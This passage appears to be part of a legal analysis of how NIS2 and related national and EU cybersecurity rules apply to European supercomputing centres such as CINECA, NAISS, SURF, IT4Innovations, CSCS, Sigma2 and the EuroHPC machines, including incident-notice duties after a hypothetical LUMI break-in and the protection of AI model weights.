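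CINECA might also come under the fourth annex, because universities treat it as an in-house supplier and can give it work without a tender. But the annex refers to companies and CINECA is a consortium, so the category may not apply. "In-house" also has a different meaning in procurement law than in the directive's recital on data centres. A supplier that is in-house under procurement law can still process data for dozens of separate organisations, and so fall outside the exception for a data centre that serves only its owner.

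ACN supervises covered organisations and houses the national CSIRT. A presentation by CSI Piemonte, *Il Decreto Legislativo n. 138/2024 e il recepimento della Direttiva (UE) 2022/2555* (2025), lists separate baseline measures and definitions of a significant incident for essential and important entities. As a cloud provider, CINECA would also have to follow the more detailed Implementing Regulation. A university that ACN identified as an important entity would have to meet only the lighter Italian baseline, even if it ran a similar machine.

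### Sweden: private universities in, state universities mostly out

Sweden used the education option only for private institutions. Its Cybersecurity Act, Svensk författningssamling's *Cybersäkerhetslag* (2025), took effect on 15 January 2026 and covers private education providers that are at least medium-sized and are allowed to award degrees. A state university is covered only for another reason, such as offering data centre services.

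The inquiry that prepared Sweden's law proposed covering every university. The government rejected this in its bill, *Ett starkt skydd för nätverks- och informationssystem*, because it did not think being a state authority was enough to bring a university under the law. Lund University and the Swedish Defence Research Agency had supported the wider scope. Uppsala University asked for money to meet the requirements, and for more support and dialogue instead of more control systems.

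The government agreed with the Karolinska Institutet, a medical university in Stockholm, that the law should not disadvantage Swedish universities relative to those in other member states without good reason. But it considered a high level of security important at private institutions doing critical research, so it covered them by default. It did not explain why this matters less at the 31 state universities and university colleges, which do most of Sweden's academic research. The act covers Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg by default because a foundation owns it, while a state university with the same laboratories may be outside the act. Chalmers has hosted Alvis, a national computing cluster for AI research.

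The Swedish government can exempt individual private institutions for special reasons, for example if they do little research or no critical research. It was due to decide on the first exemptions on 29 January 2026. Chalmers is an essential entity unless the government has exempted it, which is unlikely because it is a large research university.

Swedish state universities are government authorities. The act covers authorities that can take decisions affecting people's or companies' rights in cross-border movement. The same condition excludes most supercomputing centres under the directive. In the bill, the government said that counting indirect effects would be too broad a reading, since every hiring decision by every authority would then qualify. This weighs against a reading that could be argued for universities, in which admitting a foreign student or hiring a foreign researcher is such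 a decision.

Andersson (2026), head of administration at Södertörn University, relies on this passage in *Webbinarium angående cybersäkerhetslagens tillämpningsområde*. Andersson told other universities in the webinar that it was a "more than reasonable" interpretation that the act does not cover them as state authorities. Andersson had asked all of them in December 2025 for a different interpretation and received none. That is weak support, because a university that privately disagreed had little reason to volunteer for new duties. The bill also stops short of Andersson's conclusion, because under it state universities with the power to take such decisions should be covered, and it does not specify whether any have that power.

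Swedish universities have not all reached the same conclusion about whether the new Cybersecurity Act applies to them. In March, Uppsala University's *New Cybersecurity Act introduces stricter requirements for digital security* (2026) reported that the vice-chancellor had ordered an investigation into the question. In May, Karolinska Institutet's *The requirements on KI of the new cybersecurity act* (2026) announced an analysis of how far selected departments already complied.

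### The national machines at Linköping

NAISS, Sweden's national organisation for academic supercomputing, is part of Linköping University, a state university. A procurement notice, Linköpings universitet's *Sweden-Linköping* (2023), lists the university itself as the buyer of a supercomputer. So if the act applies to the national machines, it binds the university.

The most likely basis is digital infrastructure. In *Webbinarium angående cybersäkerhetslagens tillämpningsområde*, Byers (2026) presented Linköping University's slides at the same event and argued for a narrow reading of that category. Byers discussed universities in general, not the national machines, but three of the arguments are relevant to those machines.

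Byers argues in the slides that a service is not on demand, and so not a cloud, if someone at the provider has to approve or configure it by hand. Byers advises universities that do not want to offer a cloud service to add a manual step to the ordering process. A panel's approval of each supercomputing project could count as such a step, though nobody approves the individual jobs that follow.

Byers observes that most university data centres exist for the university's own use, and that housing a partner's server, even for payment, is usually a quick solution to a practical problem rather than the facility's purpose. That reading is sensible for a campus server room, but it does not work for national machines, because the university bought and runs them for researchers throughout Sweden.

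Byers also points to recitals that describe cloud and data centre services as cross-border, and doubts that lawmakers meant to cover a provider with a few local customers. The definitions do not require services to be cross-border, so the argument is weak in law. It also would not help Linköping, because the university hosts Arrhenius, a EuroHPC supercomputer with users in other countries. Linköpings universitet's job notice *AI Training Program Officer at the AI factory Mimer* (2026) also advertises supercomputer access for start-ups, smaller companies and government agencies through Mimer, an EU-backed AI centre that NAISS hosts.

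Linköping University is therefore probably a data centre provider under the act, although the general approach taken by the university's specialist suggests it is not. The university does not seem to have published a formal decision.

A student health service could also bring a university under the act. Most Swedish universities have one, and health care providers are in Annex I. Byers explains that the outcome depends on what the service offers and who works there. A university that employs nurses or doctors to treat students may be a health care provider, while one that buys the service from someone else is not. Drug research can also count, but only if the university does development as well as research. If any of these activities brings a university under the act, its supercomputer is covered too. *Konsekvensutredning MCFFS 2026:11* (2026), an impact assessment by the Swedish civil defence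 agency, Myndigheten för civilt försvar, confirms that the act applies to a covered organisation's entire operations.

The consequences would be considerable, because every state authority covered by the act is an essential entity, regardless of its size or why it is covered. The supervisor may carry out regular security audits or have an independent body do so, but the act sets no interval.

Supervision is divided by sector. Under Svensk författningssamling's *Cybersäkerhetsförordning* (2025), the ordinance that accompanies the act, the Post and Telecom Authority (PTS) supervises digital infrastructure. The county administrative board of Östergötland supervises research and public administration in the Linköping area, and a health care inspectorate supervises care providers. If several of them supervise one university, they have to agree on how to share the work.

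Incident reports in Sweden now go to the signals intelligence agency, FRA. They first went to the civil defence agency, but Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning om ändring i cybersäkerhetsförordningen (2025:1507)* (2026) moved the CSIRT and the national contact point to FRA from 1 July 2026. Spain similarly places its public-sector response team inside its intelligence service. The Swedish act sets the same deadlines as the directive.

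### The Netherlands: SURF now, universities later

Staatsblad's *Cyberbeveiligingswet* (2026), dated 8 July, has applied since 15 August. It should already cover SURF, which runs the Dutch national supercomputer Snellius, but its obligations have not yet started for the universities that own SURF. The law leaves NIS2's option to cover educational institutions to a ministerial regulation.

SURF is a cooperative of universities, vocational colleges, medical centres and research institutes, with its own legal personality. *Internetconsultatie Cyberbeveiligingswet (NIS2)*, SURF's response to the consultation on the act, mentions more than fifty services for members, including security services. SURF also manages the members' shared network. Several of these activities match types in Annex I, such as cloud computing and managed security services. The members pay, so the doubt about free academic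 computing hardly applies to SURF.

SURF cannot rely on the in-house exception either, because its members are separate legal entities. It has several hundred employees, which makes it an essential entity if this analysis is right. SURF does not seem to have stated its class publicly. The Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (RDI) supervises the digital infrastructure sector.

The universities' position depends on the education minister. *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2026), a letter to parliament of 24 June, sets out the minister's plans to designate all publicly funded universities and universities of applied sciences as important entities. A draft regulation opened for public comment on 12 June. The minister wanted it to take effect as soon as possible after the act, but no final version appears to have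 come out yet.

As soon as its designation took effect, a university would have to register and to report significant incidents, and it could ask a CSIRT for help. The duty to take security measures would follow 36 months later, in January 2030 if the designation took effect in January 2027. Until then, the supervisor could not examine under this act whether the university had tried to prevent a break-in.

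This delay may not help a university that already offers cloud or data centre services to outsiders. It belongs to a listed type of entity whether or not the minister designates it, so it could claim the delay only by arguing that the education rules replace the general ones.

The minister chose the lighter class on the grounds that the sector is under the law only because the Netherlands chose to include it, and that the strictest supervision would burden it too heavily. Vocational colleges and private institutions stay outside because the directive's option emphasises critical research. Yet the designation would include every publicly funded university of applied sciences, whether or not it does critical research.

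The universities had opposed the plan. A May 2025 letter on the website of MBO Raad (2025), the association of vocational colleges, objects that designation would create bureaucracy without making higher education safer, and that nobody had tested whether the Education Inspectorate could take on the new supervisory task. The minister has kept the Inspectorate in that role but addressed part of the complaint about cost. Universities and universities of applied sciences receive about €9 million a year for cybersecurity from 2026, and the government is adding €80 million up to 2031 that research institutes can also use. The Inspectorate and the planned CSIRT together will cost another €5.9 million a year.

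That CSIRT is SURFcert, SURF's existing response team. SURF would have to set up a new legal entity for it, and both chambers of parliament must first see the plan. Other covered organisations report to the national team by default, because Staatsblad (2026), the decree that implements the act, assigns the CSIRT role to the responsible minister and allows exceptions. If an intruder used a student's stolen account to reach Snellius, SURF would therefore report to the national CSIRT and the student's university to SURFcert, and the two teams would have to recognise that both reports concerned the same attack.

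Research organisations that are not universities have another supervisor. The Dutch NCSC's *Doorverwijsboom Cyberbeveiligingswet* (2026), a chart for finding the right authority, assigns each of these research organisations to the ministry responsible for the field it studies. This rule would be hard to apply to a supercomputing centre, which serves every field, but SURF avoids the problem because it fits under digital infrastructure.

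### Czechia: IT4Innovations in Ostrava

Czechia went furthest with the education option. Its act, Sbírka zákonů's *Zákon o kybernetické bezpečnosti* (2025), has been in force since 1 November 2025. The act lists science, research and education as a sector, according to Eduverse's *Czechia — Zákon č. 264/2025 Sb., o kybernetické bezpečnosti*. It also applies a size test, so a medium-sized or large organisation that provides a listed service is covered without a minister having to designate it individually.

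The Czech act sorts organisations into a higher-duty and a lower-duty regime, which roughly correspond to essential and important entities. *Přehledně nový zákon o kybernetické bezpečnosti* (2025), a guide from the Czech industry confederation Svaz průmyslu a dopravy ČR, lists the three decrees that fill in the details: number 408 on regulated services, 409 on security measures in the higher regime and 410 on those in the lower one.

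The supervisor is NÚKIB, the national cybersecurity agency. It showed how universities might fare in a guide to the draft law, NÚKIB's *Dopady zákona o kybernetické bezpečnosti na vysoké školy* (2023), which works through three imaginary examples:

- **University A** does sensitive research and gets most of its project funding from public sources. It is in the higher regime.
- **University B** is large and does research, but none that is sensitive. It is in the lower regime.
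- **University C** does no research at all. It is still in the lower regime, because it exercises powers that the state has delegated to it.

In all three cases the strictest applicable regime governs the whole organisation.

IT4Innovations, which runs the Karolina supercomputer, is an institute of VSB – Technical University of Ostrava. The university is the legal entity, and as a large research university it resembles A or B. It is therefore almost certainly covered by the act, but neither it nor NÚKIB appears to have published which regime applies. Sensitive research would put it in the higher regime, and cloud or data centre services for outside users might too. NÚKIB wrote the guide two years before the final decrees, so the criteria may have changed.

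Under the act, organisations work out for themselves whether they qualify. According to slides by CESNET (2025), the Czech research network, those that do have 60 days from the start of the new rules to notify NÚKIB, and a year from the registration decision to begin applying the measures. NÚKIB's head of regulation confirms the November start in *Zákon č. 264/2025 Sb., o kybernetické bezpečnosti* (Kučínský, 2025), so the first notifications were due around the end of 2025. A university that NÚKIB registered in February 2026 would have until February 2027, so an intrusion in Ostrava in late 2026 could still fall in the transition period. The industry confederation advises organisations to set up incident reporting during the transition year.

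### Switzerland: a duty to report, and little else

Since 1 April 2025, operators of critical infrastructure in Switzerland have had to report cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) within 24 hours of discovering them. They then have 14 days to complete the report.

The duty to report cyberattacks covers the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano because it is a unit of ETH Zurich, a university. *Failure to report cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, an article by the law firm CMS, lists universities among the organisations in Article 74b of the Information Security Act. Those with fewer than 2,000 students are exempt, but ETH Zurich has more than ten times that number. The duty also applies to cloud providers and data centres in Switzerland, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Reporting obligation for cyber attacks on critical infrastructures*, so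 ETH Zurich could hardly avoid it by arguing that a supercomputing service is not a university activity.

The Swiss NCSC tells organisations whether the duty applies to them and, as CMS explains, issues a formal decision on request. This would be useful to a German university that is unsure whether its computing service is "negligible".

According to NCSC's *Information on the reporting obligation*, attacks that must be reported include those that threaten the functioning of critical infrastructure or have led to information being manipulated or leaked. The intrusion at CSCS in May 2020 would probably qualify, since the centre had to close off access to its machines. The criterion on leaks is simpler than the one in the Implementing Regulation, where it is unclear whether users' own files count.

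In other respects the Swiss duty is narrower than NIS2. It covers only attacks, so a cooling failure that stopped the Alps supercomputer for a month would not be reportable. It has no equivalent of NIS2's ten categories of security measures, audits or management duties. ETH Zurich would comply fully with this law if it reported every attack on time, even if it never fixed the weakness that let the attackers in. Data protection law and the university's own rules would still require some security, but the NCSC does not inspect the centre as Traficom can inspect CSC.

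Fines for failing to report became possible on 1 October 2025, after an initial six months without penalties, according to SME Portal's *Critical infrastructure cyberattacks must be reported*, a government guide for businesses.

A law that requires incident reports but not security measures mainly helps other centres. If ETH Zurich quickly reports a stolen account, the NCSC can warn universities that have not yet noticed anything, whereas a security duty would make the account harder to steal in the first place. The first Dutch universities under the new regulation would be in much the same position for three years, although the Dutch rules also cover incidents that involve no attacker.

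### Norway: the 2016 rules

Norway adopts much EU law through the European Economic Area, but it has set no date for NIS2. Its Digital Security Act implements the 2016 NIS directive and came into force on 1 October 2025, as Karlstad of the law firm Schjødt reports. The EU had already repealed that directive by then. Parliament passed the act in December 2023, but it could not take effect without a detailed regulation. The justice ministry consulted on a draft of that regulation in *Høringsnotat om forslag til forskrift til digitalsikkerhetsloven*.

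The 2016 directive has no research sector and no option to include education institutions, so the Norwegian act does not cover universities as such. The directive does not cover data centre services either, so the best argument for covering the national supercomputers is that they are a cloud service. If a centre successfully argues that its batch queues are not elastic enough for it to be a cloud service, it would be outside the Norwegian act, whereas in the other countries it would usually still be covered as a data centre provider.

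The older definition of a cloud requires a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources" but, unlike the NIS2 definition, does not require on-demand administration. Manual approval of projects would therefore matter less in Norway than Byers thinks it does in Sweden. Elasticity and payment would still be open to argument.

Sigma2 manages the national supercomputers and belongs to Sikt, the state agency for shared services in education and research. The 2016 rules exempt small digital service providers, so Sigma2's small staff alone might put it outside the act, unless Sikt's much larger staff also counts. The government plans to expand the national infrastructure, building on Sigma2, according to Kunnskapsdepartementet's *Tildelingsbrev Sikt 2026*, the education ministry's annual instructions to the agency. If Sigma2 grows as a result, it would find it harder to rely on the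 exemption.

According to a January article in the legal journal Lov&Data (2026), NIS2 is still a future requirement, and organisations that already comply with the Digital Security Act should need little extra work to meet it. That may be true of a power company, but a supercomputing centre outside the act would have only its voluntary measures to build on.

### All the centres compared

In the table, "confirmed" means the centre or a public authority has said publicly that the rules apply, or has certified the centre under them. "Inferred" means the answer follows from the law's wording and the centre's activities. An entry of 24 hours refers only to the first warning. The audit column shows when an outside audit or a fixed self-check becomes compulsory.

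| Country and centre | Legal form | Route to coverage | Audit duty | First incident report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland: CSC | Company owned by the state and higher education institutions | NIS2, as a cloud and data centre provider | If Traficom orders one after a serious incident or serious neglect | 24 hours | Confirmed; route inferred |
| Germany: Jülich | Company owned by the federal government and a state | NIS2, as a data centre provider | If the BSI orders one | 24 hours | Confirmed; route inferred |
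| Germany: HLRS | Part of the University of Stuttgart | NIS2, as a data centre provider, unless the activity is negligible | If the BSI orders one | 24 hours, if covered | Inferred |
| Germany: LRZ | Part of the Bavarian Academy | NIS2, as a data centre provider | If the BSI orders one | 24 hours | Inferred |
| Spain: BSC | Public consortium | National Security Framework, as a public body | Self-assessment every two years | No deadline in hours | Confirmed |
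| France: IDRIS, CINES and CEA | Public bodies (IDRIS is part of the CNRS) | State security policy; possibly stricter rules | Yearly internal review | No deadline in hours under the state policy | Policy confirmed; stricter rules mostly confidential |
| Italy: CINECA | Consortium of universities, research bodies and ministries | NIS2, as a cloud provider | If ACN orders one | 24 hours | Inferred |
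| Sweden: NAISS, Linköping | Part of a state university | NIS2, as a data centre provider | If the supervisor orders one | 24 hours, if covered | Inferred and open to dispute |
| Netherlands: SURF | Cooperative of education and research institutions | NIS2, as a cloud provider | If the supervisor orders one | 24 hours | Inferred |
| Czechia: IT4Innovations | Part of a public university | NIS2, through the research and education sector | Depends on the regime | 24 hours, after the transition year | Inferred |
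| Switzerland: CSCS | Part of ETH Zurich | Reporting law that names universities | None under that law | 24 hours, for attacks only | Inferred |
| Norway: Sigma2 | Company under a state agency | 2016 rules, if it is a cloud provider and large enough | No fixed interval | Without undue delay, if covered | Unsettled |

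## Supercomputers owned by the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) shares responsibility for the security of LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 and JUPITER with each machine's national hosting entity. National law binds the host, and an EU regulation very probably binds the Joint Undertaking as owner or part-owner. The two also have a contract with each other, but the scientists who store files on the machines are not parties to it.

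### Owner, host and users

CSC hosts LUMI, CINECA hosts Leonardo, the Barcelona centre hosts MareNostrum 5 and Forschungszentrum Jülich hosts JUPITER. The Joint Undertaking also co-owns smaller "mid-range" machines. For these, the EU pays up to 35 per cent of the purchase and operating costs and receives a matching share of the computing time.

The EU is adding more such machines by setting up AI Factories, which offer AI developers computing time and technical support. EU Space (2026) counts 19 AI Factories, with 15 new AI-optimised supercomputers and one major upgrade. EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 67/2024* (2024) confirms that the Joint Undertaking will own the AI-optimised machines and entrust their operation to hosts.

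Users come from well beyond the host country. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* on AI Factories list Israel, Tunisia and the United Kingdom among the countries eligible for the EU's share of time on some older machines. Access through these calls is free. In return, users generally promise to acknowledge the computing time in publications, help with publicity and submit a report, but these general commitments do not include security.

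A host can be paid even when users have free access. EuroHPC JU's *Hosting Agreement* (2022), a draft contract for mid-range machines, reimburses the host's operating costs at a set price per hour allocated to the Joint Undertaking. This resembles the sickness funds' payments to hospitals in *Smits and Peerbooms* and strengthens the case that a host provides a paid service under NIS2.

### The EU's cybersecurity law for its own bodies

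NIS2 takes effect through national laws, which do not suit the EU's own institutions well. The EU therefore passed a parallel law for them, Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2023/2841 (European Parliament and Council, *Laying down measures for a high common level of cybersecurity*, 2023). It did not have to be transposed into national law and entered into force on 7 January 2024 (EU Monitor, *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2023/2841*, 2023).

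The Regulation binds "Union entities", meaning institutions, bodies, offices and agencies "set up by or pursuant to" the EU treaties. It does not name the Joint Undertaking, but the definition fits because the Council created the Joint Undertaking by regulation under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which provides for joint research undertakings. The European Court of Auditors includes EuroHPC in its report on EU joint undertakings. Member states and private associations also belong to the Joint Undertaking, but that does not change how the EU set it up. The Joint Undertaking does not seem to have confirmed publicly that the Regulation binds it.

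If it does, the Joint Undertaking had to complete four steps:

- an internal framework for managing cybersecurity risks by April 2025
- an assessment of how mature its security is by July 2025, repeated at least every two years
- security measures by September 2025
- a cybersecurity plan by January 2026.

Some of the measures are stricter than those in NIS2. The Regulation requires multi-factor authentication "as a norm", while NIS2 requires it only where appropriate. An EU body must also improve its procurement rules by including contractual duties to report incidents.

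The Joint Undertaking would report significant incidents to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU bodies, on the same timetable as under NIS2. Within 24 hours it must also inform the authorities in Luxembourg, the member state where it is located. After a break-in at LUMI, CERT-EU would notify Finland, because it must notify a member state when it learns of a significant incident on that state's territory.

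The Interinstitutional Cybersecurity Board, made up mostly of representatives of EU institutions and bodies, supervises compliance. It can issue warnings, request an outside audit and, as a last resort, recommend that member states and other EU bodies suspend data flows to the offender, but it cannot impose fines. The board reports every year on how EU bodies apply the Regulation. It adopted its second report, *Annual Report 2025* (2025), last December. The Commission's own review is due in January 2027.

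### Machines that someone else operates

Article 6 of the Regulation requires an EU body's framework to cover its entire unclassified "ICT environment", including outsourced assets and services "hosted by third parties". This wording seems to cover a supercomputer that the Joint Undertaking owns and CSC runs in Kajaani.

The Joint Undertaking's ICT environment is better read as including the supercomputers it owns outright, because providing supercomputers is its main task and Article 6 covers operational systems as well as office ones. The Joint Undertaking could argue that the term covers only the systems its own staff use, such as email and grant software. The recitals support this a little, because they begin with the needs of the "European administration". The wider reading is less certain for a mid-range machine of which the Joint Undertaking owns only a third.

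Even on the wider reading, the Regulation binds only the owner, the Joint Undertaking. CERT-EU cannot demand a report from CSC, and the board cannot warn CSC. The Joint Undertaking must therefore use the hosting agreement to get the security it needs.

This matters most in Barcelona, because Spain has no NIS2 law. MareNostrum 5's operator therefore has no reporting deadline in hours, while the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which owns the machine, has probably had a 24-hour deadline since January 2024. But those 24 hours start only when the Joint Undertaking becomes aware of an incident, and it will usually depend on the operator to tell it.

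The Regulation can also stop applying to a machine that is still in use. Under the draft agreement, the Joint Undertaking's share passes to the host once the machine has fully depreciated, normally after five years. From then on, only the host's national law would apply, even if the users and their files stayed the same.

The arrangement could differ for AI gigafactories, the much larger sites that the EU plans next. EuroHPC JU says that public funders may support them by buying computing capacity over five years. An EU body that bought capacity without owning the machine would have a weaker claim that the hardware is its asset, although the computing could still count as an outsourced service.

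### Security terms in the hosting agreement

The EuroHPC Regulation, which the Council adopted in 2021, leaves most security details to contracts. Article 10 requires the Joint Undertaking to sign a hosting agreement with each host. The agreement must oblige the host to keep the machine secure and to protect personal data and trade secrets.

EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)569* (2020) defines an "industrial-grade" supercomputer as one designed to meet stricter security and confidentiality requirements than those for scientific use. EuroHPC JU (2024) made facility security one of its criteria for selecting hosts for these machines. A company that trains a model on an ordinary research machine may therefore not get industrial-grade confidentiality.

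The 2022 draft shows what a host may have to promise. It is only a template, with drafting errors such as a circular definition of "mid-range supercomputer", and the signed agreements for LUMI and the other large machines may differ from it.

**Security.** The host must prevent unauthorised use "by all reasonable means". The minimum measures include intrusion detection, firewalls, network segmentation, vulnerability scanning and staff training. They also require user authentication, but not a second factor. The host must keep the EuroHPC machine functionally separate from its national systems, and physically separate where possible. Any stricter promises in the host's application become part of the contract.

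The Joint Undertaking may audit the host and visit the site with seven days' notice. The only audit report required every year covers the use of computing time, so a host could submit it on time for years without anyone testing its cybersecurity.

The host must inform the Joint Undertaking and users "without delay" about incidents "impacting the use" of the machine. If the whole machine is down for more than 24 hours, the host must tell the Joint Undertaking within 48 hours of the start of the outage. The host's performance reports must also mention security incidents. These terms suit outages better than data theft, because an intruder who quietly copies files may not affect anyone's use of the machine.

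The template predates Regulation 2023/2841, which may explain why its notice clause is too narrow for an owner that now has a 24-hour deadline. The Governing Board approved new model agreements for AI Factories in December 2024, a year after the Regulation, and new hosts need its prior approval to deviate from them. A better notice clause in those models would therefore apply to every new AI Factory machine.

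**Liability.** The Joint Undertaking can cut its payments, claim up to €1 million a year in fixed damages for serious or repeated breaches, and terminate the agreement if the host does not remedy a serious breach within 60 days. The host's total liability normally cannot exceed the machine's remaining value. If that value falls evenly over five years, the cap for a €30 million machine is €12 million after three years. A theft in the fourth year may still do as much harm as one in the first. The cap does not apply to gross negligence or deliberate misconduct, or where a third party sues the Joint Undertaking.

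The host is not liable for incidents attributable to users' negligence or misuse. If someone broke in through a stolen account, the host could blame the scientist who left a login key unprotected. The Joint Undertaking could reply that a well-run centre expects keys to be stolen and should confine an intruder to one account.

### What users agree to

LUMI's terms of use place most of the risk on the user. They require users to promptly report stolen credentials or unauthorised use of their accounts, but do not commit CSC, acting for the LUMI consortium, to tell users when someone has broken into the machine (LUMI, 2026). CSC collects users' contact details partly to notify them of "other important issues", but this stated purpose does not oblige it to send any notice.

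CSC promises to protect the confidentiality of users' content "at all times", as the law permits. Under the same terms, people use the service at their own risk, and CSC excludes its liability for "any loss or injury". The 2022 hosting template provides for a narrower exclusion, covering indirect damage such as lost profits or lost user data. Finnish courts generally do not let a party rely on such a clause if it acted intentionally or with gross negligence, but CSC would probably not have to pay for an ordinary mistake.

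CINECA's documents for Leonardo also place duties on users. CINECA (2024) prohibits any attempt to bypass security controls, as well as any use that the EU's AI Act does not allow. CINECA's *Service Model description* (2026) sets out roles and responsibilities and includes security guidelines for using the service.

These laws and contracts have different enforcers:

| Source of the duty | Who is bound | Who can enforce it | Main consequences |
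|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 2023/2841 | Joint Undertaking | Interinstitutional Cybersecurity Board | Warnings and audits, but no fines |
| National cybersecurity law | Host | National authority | Orders and, under NIS2 laws, fines |
| Hosting agreement | Joint Undertaking and host | Either party, in the EU courts | Lower payments, damages or termination |
| LUMI's terms of use | CSC and the user | Either party, in the Helsinki District Court | Closed accounts, or damages within the limits on CSC's liability |

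A research group cannot easily enforce the hosting agreement, even though its template requires the host to inform users. Some national laws let outsiders rely on a contract if the parties meant it to benefit them, but the template does not expressly give users that right.

### A break-in at LUMI

Suppose an intruder steals a login key from a doctoral student in Portugal, gains administrator rights on LUMI, and copies LUMI's account records and the unpublished research files of a group in Kraków, which contain no personal data. Every job keeps running, and CSC discovers the intrusion on a Monday morning. The table assumes that LUMI's hosting agreement follows the 2022 template.

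| Notice | Basis | Is it owed? |
|---|---|---|
| Student to CSC | LUMI's terms of use | Yes, once the student notices the theft |
| CSC to Traficom | Finnish NIS2 law | Yes, by Tuesday morning |
| Finland to ENISA and other affected countries | Finnish NIS2 law | Yes, if it considers Poland or Portugal affected |
| CSC to the Finnish data protection ombudsman | GDPR | Yes, within 72 hours, unless the stolen account records pose little risk |
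| CSC to the account holders | GDPR | Only if the stolen records put them at high risk |
| CSC to the Joint Undertaking | Hosting agreement | Doubtful as an immediate notice, but due in a later performance report |
| Joint Undertaking to CERT-EU and Luxembourg | Regulation 2023/2841 | Probably, within 24 hours of learning of the incident |
| CERT-EU to Finland | Regulation 2023/2841 | Yes, once CERT-EU knows |
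| CSC or the Joint Undertaking to users who need to protect themselves | Finnish NIS2 law or Regulation 2023/2841 | Yes, if users need to take steps such as replacing login keys |
| Anyone to the Kraków group, about its copied files | None | No express duty |

The group may well receive an email telling it to replace its login keys. It would then know about the break-in but not that its own files were gone. If the keys did not need replacing, it might hear nothing. The Polish authorities might know by then, but under NIS2 they decide whom to tell.

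If the files contained personal data, the GDPR would require CSC to tell the group's university about the breach without undue delay, because CSC processes such data on the university's behalf. The university would then normally have to notify the Polish data protection authority. The group therefore has a right to notice if a spreadsheet of volunteers' email addresses is stolen, but not if an unpublished model worth millions is. CSC would have the same duty towards a university in Tunisia, because the GDPR applies to processors established in the EU wherever their customers are.

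If stolen files contain no personal data, the group's best argument that CSC must notify it is contractual. Finnish law recognises a duty of loyalty between contracting parties, which can include telling the other party about something that seriously affects its interests. Combined with CSC's promise of confidentiality, this duty could require CSC to report a known theft of the group's files, although the group could sue over a failure to report only after discovering the theft.

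The host and the Joint Undertaking could settle the matter by adding a clause to the user terms that requires the host to tell a project's leader when someone has copied the project's files. This would not need new legislation, because the 2022 template has them draft those terms together.

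## Whether the duties protect AI model weights

NIS2 requires a covered centre to protect the confidentiality of the data it stores, including model weights. The centre will probably protect an unreleased model like any other research file unless someone tells it that the model is valuable, and NIS2 does not require users to do so. The EU's AI Act explicitly mentions weights, but its security duty applies to the developers of the most powerful models, and the best-known national models are too small to be covered automatically.

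### Confidentiality in the text of NIS2

NIS2 does not mention model weights or any other research data. It still covers a checkpoint on a project's disk, because the definition of security in Article 6(2) includes the confidentiality of stored data.

Article 6(2) protects the data a system holds, whoever owns them, so it covers a user's checkpoint even if the checkpoint is not part of the system. A centre could argue that it is not part of the system, because Article 6(1) counts digital data as part of a network and information system only if the data serve the system's operation, use, protection or maintenance. A user's checkpoint arguably serves none of these purposes.

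Two other provisions make a user's loss relevant. Under Article 21(1), a centre's measures must "prevent or minimise the impact of incidents on recipients" of its services, and a research group with an account is a recipient. Article 6(9) defines risk as the potential for "loss or disruption", so a loss counts even if it disrupts nothing. Section 7 of the Finnish act, in Suomen säädöskokoelma, likewise lists the recipients of services alongside the continuity of the organisation's own operations.

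How much protection model weights get depends on what is "appropriate and proportionate". A centre that is a cloud or data centre provider must determine this by classifying its assets.

### How classification decides the protection of a checkpoint

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation requires such a centre to give every asset, including information, a classification level. The level reflects the asset's "sensitivity, criticality, risk and business value" and how much confidentiality, integrity, authenticity and availability it needs. Many other measures depend on that level, including how strongly users must authenticate, how the centre encrypts data, who may access backups and which staff need a background check.

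An unlabelled checkpoint gets the default level, because the centre often does not know what its users' files contain. A scan for common weight formats would find many of the models on the machine, but a downloaded public model looks much like an unreleased one, and only the developer knows which is secret. The annex does not require users to tell the centre which models are secret, but the centre must give its policy on handling assets to anyone who uses them. It could use that policy to require project leaders to label unreleased models.

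The regulation is also unclear about whose interests determine an asset's value. Its recitals refer to assets "of value to them", meaning the covered organisations, and let an organisation base the level on how disruption would affect the organisation itself. The file system would then rank high because it would be expensive to replace, while a user's model stored on it would rank low. The annex supports a wider view, because an asset's sensitivity does not depend on who owns it.

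A centre may also list its whole file system as a single asset, because the inventory only has to be as detailed as the centre's needs require. It then has to choose one protection level for everything in the system. A high level would burden astronomers who plan to publish their data anyway, while an ordinary level would give the unreleased model no extra protection. Separate storage for sensitive projects avoids this problem, but only for projects that request it.

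The annex requires access rights based on need-to-know and least privilege. On a supercomputer, the project leader usually decides who joins the project, and every member can often read the whole project directory. In a project with 20 members, an intruder could get that access by stealing a login key from any of 20 laptops. The centre can offer a smaller group with access to the checkpoint directory, but this only helps if the project leader uses it.

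Encrypted disks protect the weights if someone steals a drive or a technician takes one away. They do not help when an intruder logs in as a project member, because the file system decrypts the data for anyone with that member's permissions. The group can encrypt its checkpoints itself and keep the key elsewhere, which works for a finished model in storage. During training, however, a job that restarts unattended needs the key to load the latest checkpoint, so the machine must be able to access the key.

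The centre's contracts should, where appropriate, require its suppliers to report incidents, vet their staff and dispose of information when the contract ends. Maintenance engineers with administrator rights can read any project's files, including model weights. These duties concern the centre's suppliers, whereas a model developer is its customer. A developer that NIS2 covers must manage the risks from the centre, which is its supplier. But neither annex of the directive lists AI model development, so most developers using these machines have no such duty unless NIS2 covers them for another reason.

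### A silent copy in a risk assessment

A centre could follow the annex's procedure and still rank the theft of a model as a minor risk. The annex requires it to identify threats to confidentiality as well as availability, but the centre then sets its own risk tolerance. It must also take a business impact analysis into account when prioritising risks. That analysis covers "severe disruptions to their business operations", and copying a model undetected does not disrupt operations.

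Many organisations score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiply the two. How they define impact can change which risks rank highest. Suppose, for illustration, that a centre gives a week-long outage 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact, for a score of 10. It gives the theft of one project's files through a stolen account 4 for likelihood. If impact means disruption to the centre, the theft gets 1 for impact and a score of 4. If impact includes harm to the project, the theft might get 4 for impact and a score of 16, above the outage.

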